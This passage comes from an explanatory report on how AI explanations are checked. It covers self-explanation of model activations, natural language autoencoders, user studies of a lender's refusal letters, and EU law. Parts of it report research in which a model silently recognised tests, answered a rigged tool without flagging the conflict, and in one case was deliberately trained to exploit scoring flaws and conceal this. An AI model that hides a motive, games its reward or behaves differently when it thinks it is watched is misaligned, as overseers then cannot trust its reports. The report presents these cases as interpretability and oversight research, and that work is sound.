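The model explained itself better than Qwen3-8B explained it, and on whole activations it easily beat a related model almost nine times its size. But its predecessor explained it equally well. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which a different model can also have. Li and colleagues interpret the result the same way. Part of the larger model's disadvantage came from a conversion step, which the researchers had to add because its activations have a different length. Preparing that step in advance raised the larger model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to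 33.8.

For the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B now did better, getting 64.0% of its answers about replaced activations exactly right, against 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On hints it scored 83.4%, against 58.1%. Since each model did better than the other when explaining itself, general skill is probably not the reason for the difference. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% on replaced activations and 8.9% on hints. The untrained model predicted that a hint had changed its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but hints had changed it in about half.

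Models also needed much less training data to explain themselves than to explain another model. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself, reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen3-8B, explaining Llama, reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. This difference matters because labelling features is expensive.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. Training changes the explainer but not the model it explains, so the two are no longer the same. A lender that used this method would have one model making decisions and a retrained copy explaining them.

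The feature labels used as ground truth were also imperfect. The simulator scored them at 43.3, slightly below the trained model's descriptions, so some must have been poor. A model trained on such labels may also learn their systematic errors, and comparing its answers with more labels of the same kind would not reveal this. The answers about hints and replaced activations are more trustworthy, because anyone can check a new answer by running the experiment. Li and colleagues say that people must always validate such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

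### Does a model know itself better than others do?

The privileged access hypothesis is the idea that a model can use its internal states to explain itself better than an outsider could. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for and against it. One piece of evidence for it is that models sometimes detect when researchers insert a concept into their activations, even without training for this.

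Song and colleagues found no such advantage for sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Models estimated their own temperature no better than other models'. Barez and colleagues take this to suggest that apparent introspection may be general reasoning about how language models behave. However, the result seems to be weaker evidence against claims about activations, because software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities. The model can therefore only infer the setting from the text it has written, which another model can also read.

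Two other findings in the review are harder to dismiss. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools that read a model's activations, and these agents predicted the model's behaviour in altered situations no better than agents with only the transcripts. Other researchers showed that a system can pass standard tests of such tools without access to the model's internals. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. This fits the finding that models' own explanations had a slightly higher normalized simulatability gain than explanations borrowed from other models.

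An assessor shouldn't believe a model's report about itself merely because it came from that model. A vendor who claims a model has special knowledge of itself should report how well a different model does on the same task after the same training.

### Turning activations into text and back

All of Li and colleagues' training required correct answers from somewhere. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

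1. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a short English description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

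FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give an FVE of 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. The main training included a penalty that kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original style. To test whether the two copies had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information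 seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions had anything to do with the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "starving rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

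This suggests that the model had planned its rhyme, but adding "mouse" to an activation might just make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained instructions to choose an odd number but also a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always chose an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. The model then chose odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no number to choose. They report that the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and that they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

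### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the right activation. A description may contain enough information to locate an activation while misstating its role, just as a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did.

The lender's credit model makes this easy to see. For the applicant, C is 1, and here are two descriptions of that state:

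- "She has short employment, which raises her score but does not decide the outcome."
- "She has short employment, which is why the model refuses her."

A reconstructor can recover C = 1 from the first four words of either description, so both would get a perfect score. But intervening on C shows that the second is false, because the model still refuses her when a tester sets C to 0.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the claims NLA descriptions contain about the text the model was reading were false, and that this share stayed roughly flat throughout training. For example, a description might mention a particular historical source about a dynasty when the text discussed that dynasty but never cited the source. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring words. The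 researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to test by other methods.

They also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that the test covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what a state does. Šekrst and Geld also note that false claims about a related subject helped the reconstruction more than false claims about an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth.

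This objection is right about what the score guarantees, but Šekrst and Geld go too far in concluding that the score is completely insensitive to what a description states about a state's role. If an activation contains a plan to write "rabbit", a description that mentions the plan is both true and useful for reconstruction. But claims about purposes and reasons, such as "the model is trying to soften bad news", can be true without being useful for reconstruction, or useful without being true, and these are the claims people most want from an explanation.

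#### Evidence from outside the reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues base their main findings on evidence other than the reconstruction score. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and the researchers suspected that the training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers, then found such data. In another case, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

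Such checks are harder when the question is what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed such signs on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was low for ordinary use and generally fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. It also rose or fell as expected when they steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested.

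Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But a state that responded to artificial wording or a benchmark's format could pass the same checks, so calling the state a belief goes beyond the evidence. They argue that the tool lacks independent tests for the uses people most want, such as finding a hidden objective.

Researchers can partly fill that gap by training a hidden motive into a model, so that they know the right answer. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify the hidden motive without seeing the training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the flaws and not only on the activation. Explanations from an NLA that read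 a later layer often mentioned particular flaws but didn't mention the motive. Tests like this can therefore show that the method sometimes works, but not how often it would miss a motive that researchers hadn't put there.

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less careful than the research paper. It describes activations as encoding Claude's "thoughts" and the method as turning them into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a worrying one as proof of innocence.

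### What an independent check requires

Passing a test supports an explanation only if the explanation would probably have failed had it been false. The reconstruction score doesn't meet this condition for claims about what a state does, because the false description of the lender's C gets the same score as the true one. A test that the system has learned to pass may not meet it either. The assessor therefore needs a prediction that follows from the explanation, and an outcome that neither the explanation nor the training behind it could have determined. Šekrst and Geld would credit an explanation according to the share of its predictions that come true.

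| Method | What its own score rewards | An independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A substitute whose outputs match the model's | Change a feature in the original model and compare the answer with the graph's prediction |
| Trained description of a feature | Agreement with existing labels | Find out where the feature is active in new texts, and suppress it if the description claims an effect |
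| Trained prediction of an experiment | Agreement with the results of earlier experiments | Run the new experiment |
| Natural language autoencoder | Recovery of the activation | Change the state and see whether the model behaves as the description implies, or look for the cause in the training data |

For NLAs, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing only the part of a description that concerns the state's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score never supported that part. If it does change, a tester can steer the model with the difference and observe its behaviour. This would take little effort, but it has a weakness that they point out in the experiment with odd and even numbers. The difference may carry the content of the edit, so the model could respond as if someone had added a sentence to its prompt. A success would show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the description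 of the state was right. Their other proposal, which avoids this problem, is for developers to report what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, and to mark the second as a hypothesis until it has passed a test.

The lender could apply the same requirement to a letter that gives a missed payment as the reason for a refusal. An engineer would look for the language model's internal state representing the missed payment, suppress it, and see whether the model now grants the loan. If the model still refuses, she should also suppress the state for high debt before rejecting the letter. As a control, she should suppress a state for something the letter doesn't mention, because interfering with a network can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation. She could test only a sample of letters, and whoever trains the model to write them should not see the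 results until the assessment is over.

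## Testing the explanation on the people who will use it

Even if an engineer has confirmed that a lender's refusal letter describes its model correctly, the applicant may misread the letter, pay off only her debt, and be refused again. Tests on the model can't detect such a misreading, so the assessor also has to find out what people do after reading the letter.

### Three levels of evaluation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) sorts such tests into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

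| Level | Who takes part | Task | For the lender's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computed score stands in for quality | Calculate each letter's comprehensiveness |
| Human-grounded | Volunteers | A simplified version of the real task | Volunteers read a letter about an invented application and predict what the model would grant |
| Application-grounded | The intended recipients | The real task | Refused applicants get the letters, and the lender records how many reapply successfully |

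Each level costs more than the one before but gives more relevant evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the first level was best suited to kinds of explanation that studies with people had already validated.

The third level has limits too. The lender could hardly withhold reasons from some real applicants to create a comparison group, and an applicant's success the second time also depends on her finances. So it makes sense to compare different letters at the second level and then try the best one on real applicants.

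### A test for the lender's letters

The lender claimed that, after up to five minutes with the letter, at least 80 in 100 applicants can tell which of four altered applications the model would grant. If the test is careless, a bad letter could pass.

The participants should resemble the people the lender refuses. Volunteers from an online panel are easy to recruit, but they may be better educated than the applicants and more used to filling in forms. The assessor should at least exclude anyone trained in credit scoring and record whether each person has borrowed before.

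The task needs more care than it might seem to. The four versions suggested earlier were lower debt, no missed payment, longer employment, and lower debt with no missed payment. The model would grant only the last, but this is also the only version with two improvements, so someone who had never seen the letter would probably choose it. These four are harder to guess:

| Altered application | Warning signs left | Score | Decision |
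|---|---|---|---|
| Lower debt | Missed payment, short employment | 0.9 | Refuse |
| Lower debt and longer employment | Missed payment | 0.6 | Refuse |
| No missed payment and longer employment | High debt | 0.6 | Refuse |
| Lower debt and no missed payment | Short employment | 0.2 | Grant |

Three versions now have two improvements, and a reader who wrongly believes that short employment matters will tend to choose one of the wrong ones. Each participant should also see letters to other kinds of applicant, such as an applicant whose only warning sign is high debt, so that the result doesn't depend on a single letter.

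The test should also include a question that the letter can't answer, such as whether the debt or the missed payment counted for more. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) recommends such questions, with "cannot tell from this explanation" as a possible answer. Without that option, people can't show that they know what the explanation doesn't cover.

The assessor then assigns participants at random to three groups.

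| Group | What the letter adds to the refusal |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Empty explanation | "Our model considered your debts, payments and employment together, and your score did not meet our requirements." |
| Real explanation | "With lower debt and no missed payment, the model would have granted the loan. Changing only one of these would not have been enough." |

The first group shows how many people choose correctly using common sense alone. If 75% of them do, 80% with the real letter is only a small improvement. The second group shows whether an improvement comes from the letter's information about the decision or merely from having something to read. A fourth group could get a letter that falsely gives short employment as the reason for the decision. If that group did as well as the one with the real letter, the test would be useless.

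The main outcome should be the share of people who choose the right version, and the assessor should commit to it before seeing any results. Otherwise she could measure many outcomes and report only the one that favours the letter. Participants should keep the letter while they answer, because applicants can keep theirs and the experiment isn't meant to test memory.

The number of participants needed depends on the question. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 53 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference among three groups. "Medium-sized" here means that the standard deviation of the group averages is a quarter of that within the groups. If 60% of people succeeded with the empty letter and 80% with the real one, the lender would need about 80 people per group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

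Checking the lender's figure of 80 in 100 takes even more people. If 80% of 53 readers succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%, so the true figure could easily be below 80%. With 400 readers, the interval would be about 76% to 84%.

### Automated metrics as a substitute

A lender might prefer to compute a score for an explanation instead of recruiting hundreds of people to judge it. Researchers have many such scores for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with people's ratings. One counts how many features the explanation changes. Another, the trust score, compares how far the altered case is from known examples of its new class with how far it is from examples of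 other classes.

The three models being explained predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether someone has heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of the 85 explanations for understandability, plausibility, sufficient detail, satisfaction, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. Each explanation got about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one score.

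Across all the explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this average (r = 0.307). The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1. The results varied between models. Several metrics had moderate to strong negative correlations with ratings of the mushroom explanations, and three had positive correlations with ratings of the obesity explanations. One metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another, correlated negatively for mushrooms and positively for obesity. No metric correlated significantly with ratings of the heart disease explanations.

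Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The direction of these preferences is uncertain because the study's scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. A negative correlation could therefore mean that people preferred more changes. Most of the overall correlations were weak whichever way the scale is read.

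Combinations of metrics also predicted the ratings poorly on average. Liedeker and colleagues tested all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five types of statistical model. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. The best type of model had an average R² of −0.474, which is worse than guessing the average. In the example they describe in detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

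With only 25 to 30 explanations per model, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed weaker ones. But a metric would need to correlate strongly with human ratings to replace them, and none did across all three models.

This doesn't show that the metrics are inaccurate. The number of changed features is the same whether or not people like the explanation. The participants also only rated the explanations, and it isn't obvious that their ratings are a good standard for a metric to match.

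### Empty explanations and satisfied readers

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people queuing for a photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. Psychologists call such information placebic, after the placebo.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether ratings can separate placebic explanations from useful ones. Participants chose the age at which a person or a married couple should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. The researchers divided 189 people into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group got no explanation, and another got a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70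 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third got a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

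The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (p = 0.0025), but the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent that gave the explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. A lender that only asked applicants whether they were satisfied might therefore not notice a problem if it sent them all the empty letter.

The comparison with the group that got no explanation is less clear. Shymanski and colleagues say in their summary that useful explanations did significantly better than both placebic explanations and no explanation, but the difference in errors between useful explanations and none was not significant (p = 0.073). Only the difference in the bonuses participants earned for accuracy was significant (p = 0.036). The study would have had much less to report without the placebic group, and it needed the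 group without explanations to show that placebic explanations were no better than none.

Participants' ratings of how much the explanations had helped them did not differ significantly between the placebic and useful groups. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings (the correlation with error was −0.321), so some may have credited the explanation for their own good performance.

The researchers wrote the explanations in this study to teach people about pensions, so they are more like lessons than an account of one refusal. The result about satisfaction still applies to the lender, because an applicant is even less likely than these participants to find out whether the explanation was good.

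### Six scales and one opinion

Researchers often ask people about several qualities of an explanation, which seems more informative than asking only about satisfaction. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two kinds of explanation for why a system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One kind highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short text by a language model, which might point out that the reviewer had contradicted herself. The participants preferred the written explanations on all six scales: satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort.

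These six favourable results largely overlap. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, and trust and decision support had one of 0.96. A common test of whether two scales measure different things compares their correlation with how closely the questions within each scale are related. By this test, the correlation between satisfaction and understandability should have been below 0.84. Only mental effort was clearly distinct, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 with the other scales. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and suggest a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer.

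In Liedeker and colleagues' study, one underlying factor similarly accounted for 74.1% of the variation in ratings across the five qualities. If the lender reported that its letters scored well for clarity, trust and usefulness, all three scores might simply reflect how much people liked the letters.

People can also like an explanation that has little to do with the decision. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then told the language model to refer to the signs that people look for, such as excessive detail or a promotional tone. In another prompt, they asked it for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". They did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the classifier, so the high trust ratings are evidence of plausibility, which the prompts were designed to produce.

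### Following wrong advice

Measuring what people do is better than asking for their opinion, but an average can also mislead. Suppose the lender's officers review 100 applications with advice from the model, and the advice is correct for 80 of them.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| With explanations | 72 | 6 | 78 |

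The explanations improve the officers' decisions overall, but the officers now catch only 6 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 10. If the lender employs them mainly to catch mistakes, they do that job worse with the explanations. A test should therefore include cases in which the model is wrong and report the results for those cases separately from the results for cases in which it is right.

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people classified the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test. They received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

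Later results differ on how common this is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 user studies of AI systems that help people interpret data and make decisions. Many studies found automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system over one's own judgment, while others found little or none. Results differed even among studies with similar set-ups, in which the system makes one recommendation and a domain expert accepts or rejects it. In some systems, explanations made users more confident, but in another the same explanations made them doubt their conclusions.

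Ziadeh and Knoche blame these contradictions partly on poorly described tasks, studies without a realistic context, and too little testing with the intended users. That seems plausible, although a survey can't prove it. Empty explanations may cause the same problem as real ones. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which placebic explanations strongly increased people's agreement with a classifier. The lender can't predict from this literature how its officers will react, so it has to include wrong advice in its own test.

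### Reading too much into an explanation

A person can understand every sentence of an explanation and still draw conclusions from it that don't follow. Xuan and colleagues studied this with a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant called Alex, and showed them three kinds of explanation, one at a time:

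- a feature attribution, which showed how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered his score
- a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest changes that would have earned him a higher score
- a set of curves, which showed how his score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

The interviewees mostly read the explanations correctly when they contained the answer, but rarely noticed when they didn't. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to Alex's score, though the curves don't show this. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. Four thought a negative contribution in the feature attribution showed which way to change that fact. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

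The lender's letters can lead to the same mistakes. An applicant who learns that she needed lower debt and no missed payment might conclude that only her debt and the missed payment had raised her score, when her short employment had also raised it from 0.6 to 0.9.

More information didn't reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three explanations together, some used a second explanation to confirm their misreading of the first. A chatbot that answered their questions with a suitable explanation often left the misreading in place because it didn't explain what was wrong with their interpretation.

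Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that tells people why an explanation can't answer their question and then gives them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves. One group had only the explanation, another also had a chatbot that described the explanation's limits, and a third had the full Navigator. Nobody could use a chatbot during the final test, which had four answerable questions and six for which the right answer was "cannot tell". The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that people recognised.

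| | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| With a description of its limits | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| With the full Navigator | 65.7 | 60.6 |

Some of the improvement could come from practice, since people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study and had often heard that an explanation couldn't answer their question. But they didn't choose "cannot tell" every time, since with feature attributions the Navigator also raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 67.6% to 80.4%.

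Most of this would not have shown up in people's ratings. The Navigator raised overall accuracy from 49.3% to 76.0% for feature attributions and from 40.1% to 72.0% for curves, but people did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. In the feature-attribution groups, people who had learned only about the limits understood the explanation better than people who had not, but rated it as *less* detailed. A lender that relied on such ratings would have a reason to remove a warning about those limits from its letters.

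### Novices and experts

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared ten machine learning novices with ten experts. Both groups used software that trains models without programming and explains them with three post-hoc methods, including a version of SHAP. Novices seemed more satisfied with the explanations, while experts were more critical of their completeness and level of detail.

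The difference in satisfaction between novices and experts was marginal (p = 0.082). If the two groups were equally satisfied in general, a difference at least this large would appear in about 8% of such studies, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The analysis also split people at the middle score, which discards information about how far apart they were. With only 20 participants, the study can't confirm a difference or rule out a large one. Novices also reported more trust, but the answers to the trust questionnaire were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's α was 0.60, and researchers usually want at least 0.7).

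Even if novices had been clearly more satisfied, that could have meant either that the explanations suited them better or that they were worse at noticing what was missing. The results for the unanswerable credit questions make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

The label "expert" is also too broad. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish expertise in the subject, in data analysis, and in AI, and recommend that researchers report all three. The lender's compliance officer may know credit law but little statistics, and the engineer may have the opposite background. An applicant who works as an accountant fits neither description.

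These kinds of expertise can affect what people want explained. Ziadeh and Knoche, citing a single study, report that domain experts rely more on accounts of how the model works in general and less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often judge a case from the raw data. Domain experts using conversational AI systems want short answers they can act on, whereas novices also want the system to explain the subject's concepts. A letter that defines "missed payment" might therefore annoy a loan officer, but a first-time borrower might need the definition.

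### Recipients played by a language model

Recruiting enough of each kind of user is expensive, so researchers have tried simulating them. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. In each role, it rated explanations from five post-hoc methods on eight qualities, using a scale of 1 to 7. The main analysis used 9,988 sets of ratings.

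To measure how much the role mattered, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues used ω² (omega squared), which estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if the groups don't differ and 1 if membership of a group determines every rating. The standard formula for k groups is

ω² = (SS_between − (k − 1) × MS_within) / (SS_total + MS_within)

SS_total is the sum of the squared distances of all ratings from the overall average. SS_between is the part of that sum due to differences between the group averages. MS_within is the variance inside the groups, and subtracting it corrects for differences that chance alone would produce.

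For example, suppose three applicants rate a letter's clarity 2, 3 and 4, and three engineers rate it 4, 5 and 6. SS_between is 6, SS_total is 10 and MS_within is 1, so ω² = (6 − 1) / (10 + 1), or about 0.45. If the applicants instead gave 1, 3 and 5 and the engineers 3, 5 and 7, the group averages would be the same, but people within each group would disagree more. SS_total would rise to 22 and MS_within to 4, so ω² would fall to (6 − 4) / (22 + 4), or about 0.08.

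Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues used a variant of this analysis that allows some groups to vary more than others. The table shows their results for the role and for the explanation method.

| Quality | ω² for role | ω² for method |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived simplicity | 0.711 | 0.189 |
| Interpretability | 0.630 | 0.135 |
| Clarity | 0.596 | 0.109 |
| Actionability | 0.467 | 0.323 |
| Trust calibration | 0.304 | 0.519 |
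| Task adequacy | 0.214 | 0.653 |
| Faithfulness | 0.071 | 0.869 |
| Transparency | 0.037 | 0.814 |

The experiment provides little evidence that ease of understanding depends mostly on the recipient and faithfulness mostly on the method, even though the table appears to show this.

One reason is that the prompts specified what each role cares about. The end user's prompt included "You just want a clear, simple explanation", while the developer's gave debugging as the goal, so, unsurprisingly, the simulated end user judged simplicity most harshly. Each role also had one fixed description, and the settings kept random variation low. Ratings within a role therefore varied mainly because the explanations differed, whereas real end users also differ from one another. As the example with six raters shows, ignoring such differences can make ω² much too high.

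The low figure for faithfulness has a different problem. GPT-5.4 read the explanations but did not run the models they described, so it could only judge how faithful an explanation seemed. The prompt also named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 may have repeated what it had learned about each method's reputation. Its faithfulness ratings correlated strongly with how stable the explanations were under small changes (0.664 to 0.749), but hardly at all with a test that removes the cited features and measures the effect on the output (−0.127).

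Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues did compare the simulated ratings with those of 48 real people. The ratings covered four text explanations of two models' predictions about one telephone customer. Over the 32 combinations of explanation and quality, the average human and simulated ratings had a correlation of 0.693. But some of that agreement could arise because people and the language model both rate clarity higher than transparency, whichever explanation they read. For actionability alone, the correlation was −0.894, although four explanations are too few to say much about any single quality. The comparison also pooled all the roles, so it didn't test whether the simulated end user resembles real end users.

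Simulated recipients could still help the lender prepare its test. A language model could read 50 drafts of a letter, flag unfamiliar words, and suggest which drafts might confuse a first-time borrower. The model couldn't show how many borrowers would be confused, how much they differ, or what they would do next. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their method as a way to screen explanations before studies with people, not to replace those studies.

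### Reporting results by group

A better reason to expect an explanation's faithfulness to vary little between readers is that a definite claim about the model is true or false no matter who reads it. Readers still differ in which claim they take from the text and whether they can use it.

| Result | Does it depend on the recipient? | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a definite claim about the model is true | No | Once for each claim |
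| Which conclusions readers draw, including unsupported ones | Yes | By group, with unanswerable questions scored separately |
| Success at the task | Yes | By group, next to the result without an explanation |
| Following the model's advice | Probably, but studies conflict | By group, with right and wrong advice separated |
| Satisfaction | Probably, but the evidence is weak | By group, and never as a measure of understanding |

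An average over all recipients can hide a failure in one group. Suppose the lender tests its letter on 100 people and 80 choose the right version of the application, which seems to match the claim. Of the 60 who had borrowed before, 57 succeeded (95%), but only 23 of the 40 first-time borrowers did (57.5%). If four in five of the people the lender refuses are first-time borrowers, only about 65% of the people who receive the letter would succeed.

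The assessor should also group people by the letter they received. A letter about one warning sign is easier to understand than a letter about two that must both be removed, so a good average may come mostly from the easy letters.

She should choose these groups before the test. If she compares twenty groups afterwards at the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison will look significant even if the groups don't differ. Each group must also be large enough to support its own result. With 40 first-time borrowers, the 95% confidence interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 73%. That is enough to show that the letter falls short of 80% for this group, but not whether it works for most of them.

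## Setting a pass mark in law and standards

In the lender's experiment, 95% of experienced borrowers and 57.5% of first-time borrowers could use its letter. Someone still has to decide whether those rates are good enough. Legislators, courts and standards bodies have set requirements for explanations, but the main legal duties and standards don't include a minimum percentage. They rely on general words such as "meaningful", lists of required contents, or examples of acceptable methods.

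### What European law requires

Suppose the lender is in the European Union and bought its credit model from a vendor. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires that the lender, which the Act calls the deployer, be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The vendor must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, including the metrics for it. The instructions don't have to state how accurate the system's explanations are. They only have to describe, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The vendor could meet that requirement by correctly reporting that the model produces SHAP values, whether or not those values are faithful.

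According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person significantly affected by such a decision, here the applicant, can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. An assessor could check the stated role against the lender's actual procedure. The main elements are harder to check because the article doesn't define them. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, proposes a more practical standard in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants the explanation to enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

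It is unclear whether the applicant can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The National Law Review reports that for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. But Article 86 is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date did not change. Read alone, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

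Two other provisions, however, would probably make it hard for an applicant refused credit today to rely on Article 86, though a court might read them differently. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit models as high-risk has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators from the whole Act, apart from its prohibitions, if their high-risk systems are already in service when the postponed duties start and the design does not change significantly afterwards. A private lender that kept its old model unchanged might therefore stay exempt after 2027.

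The applicant has an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

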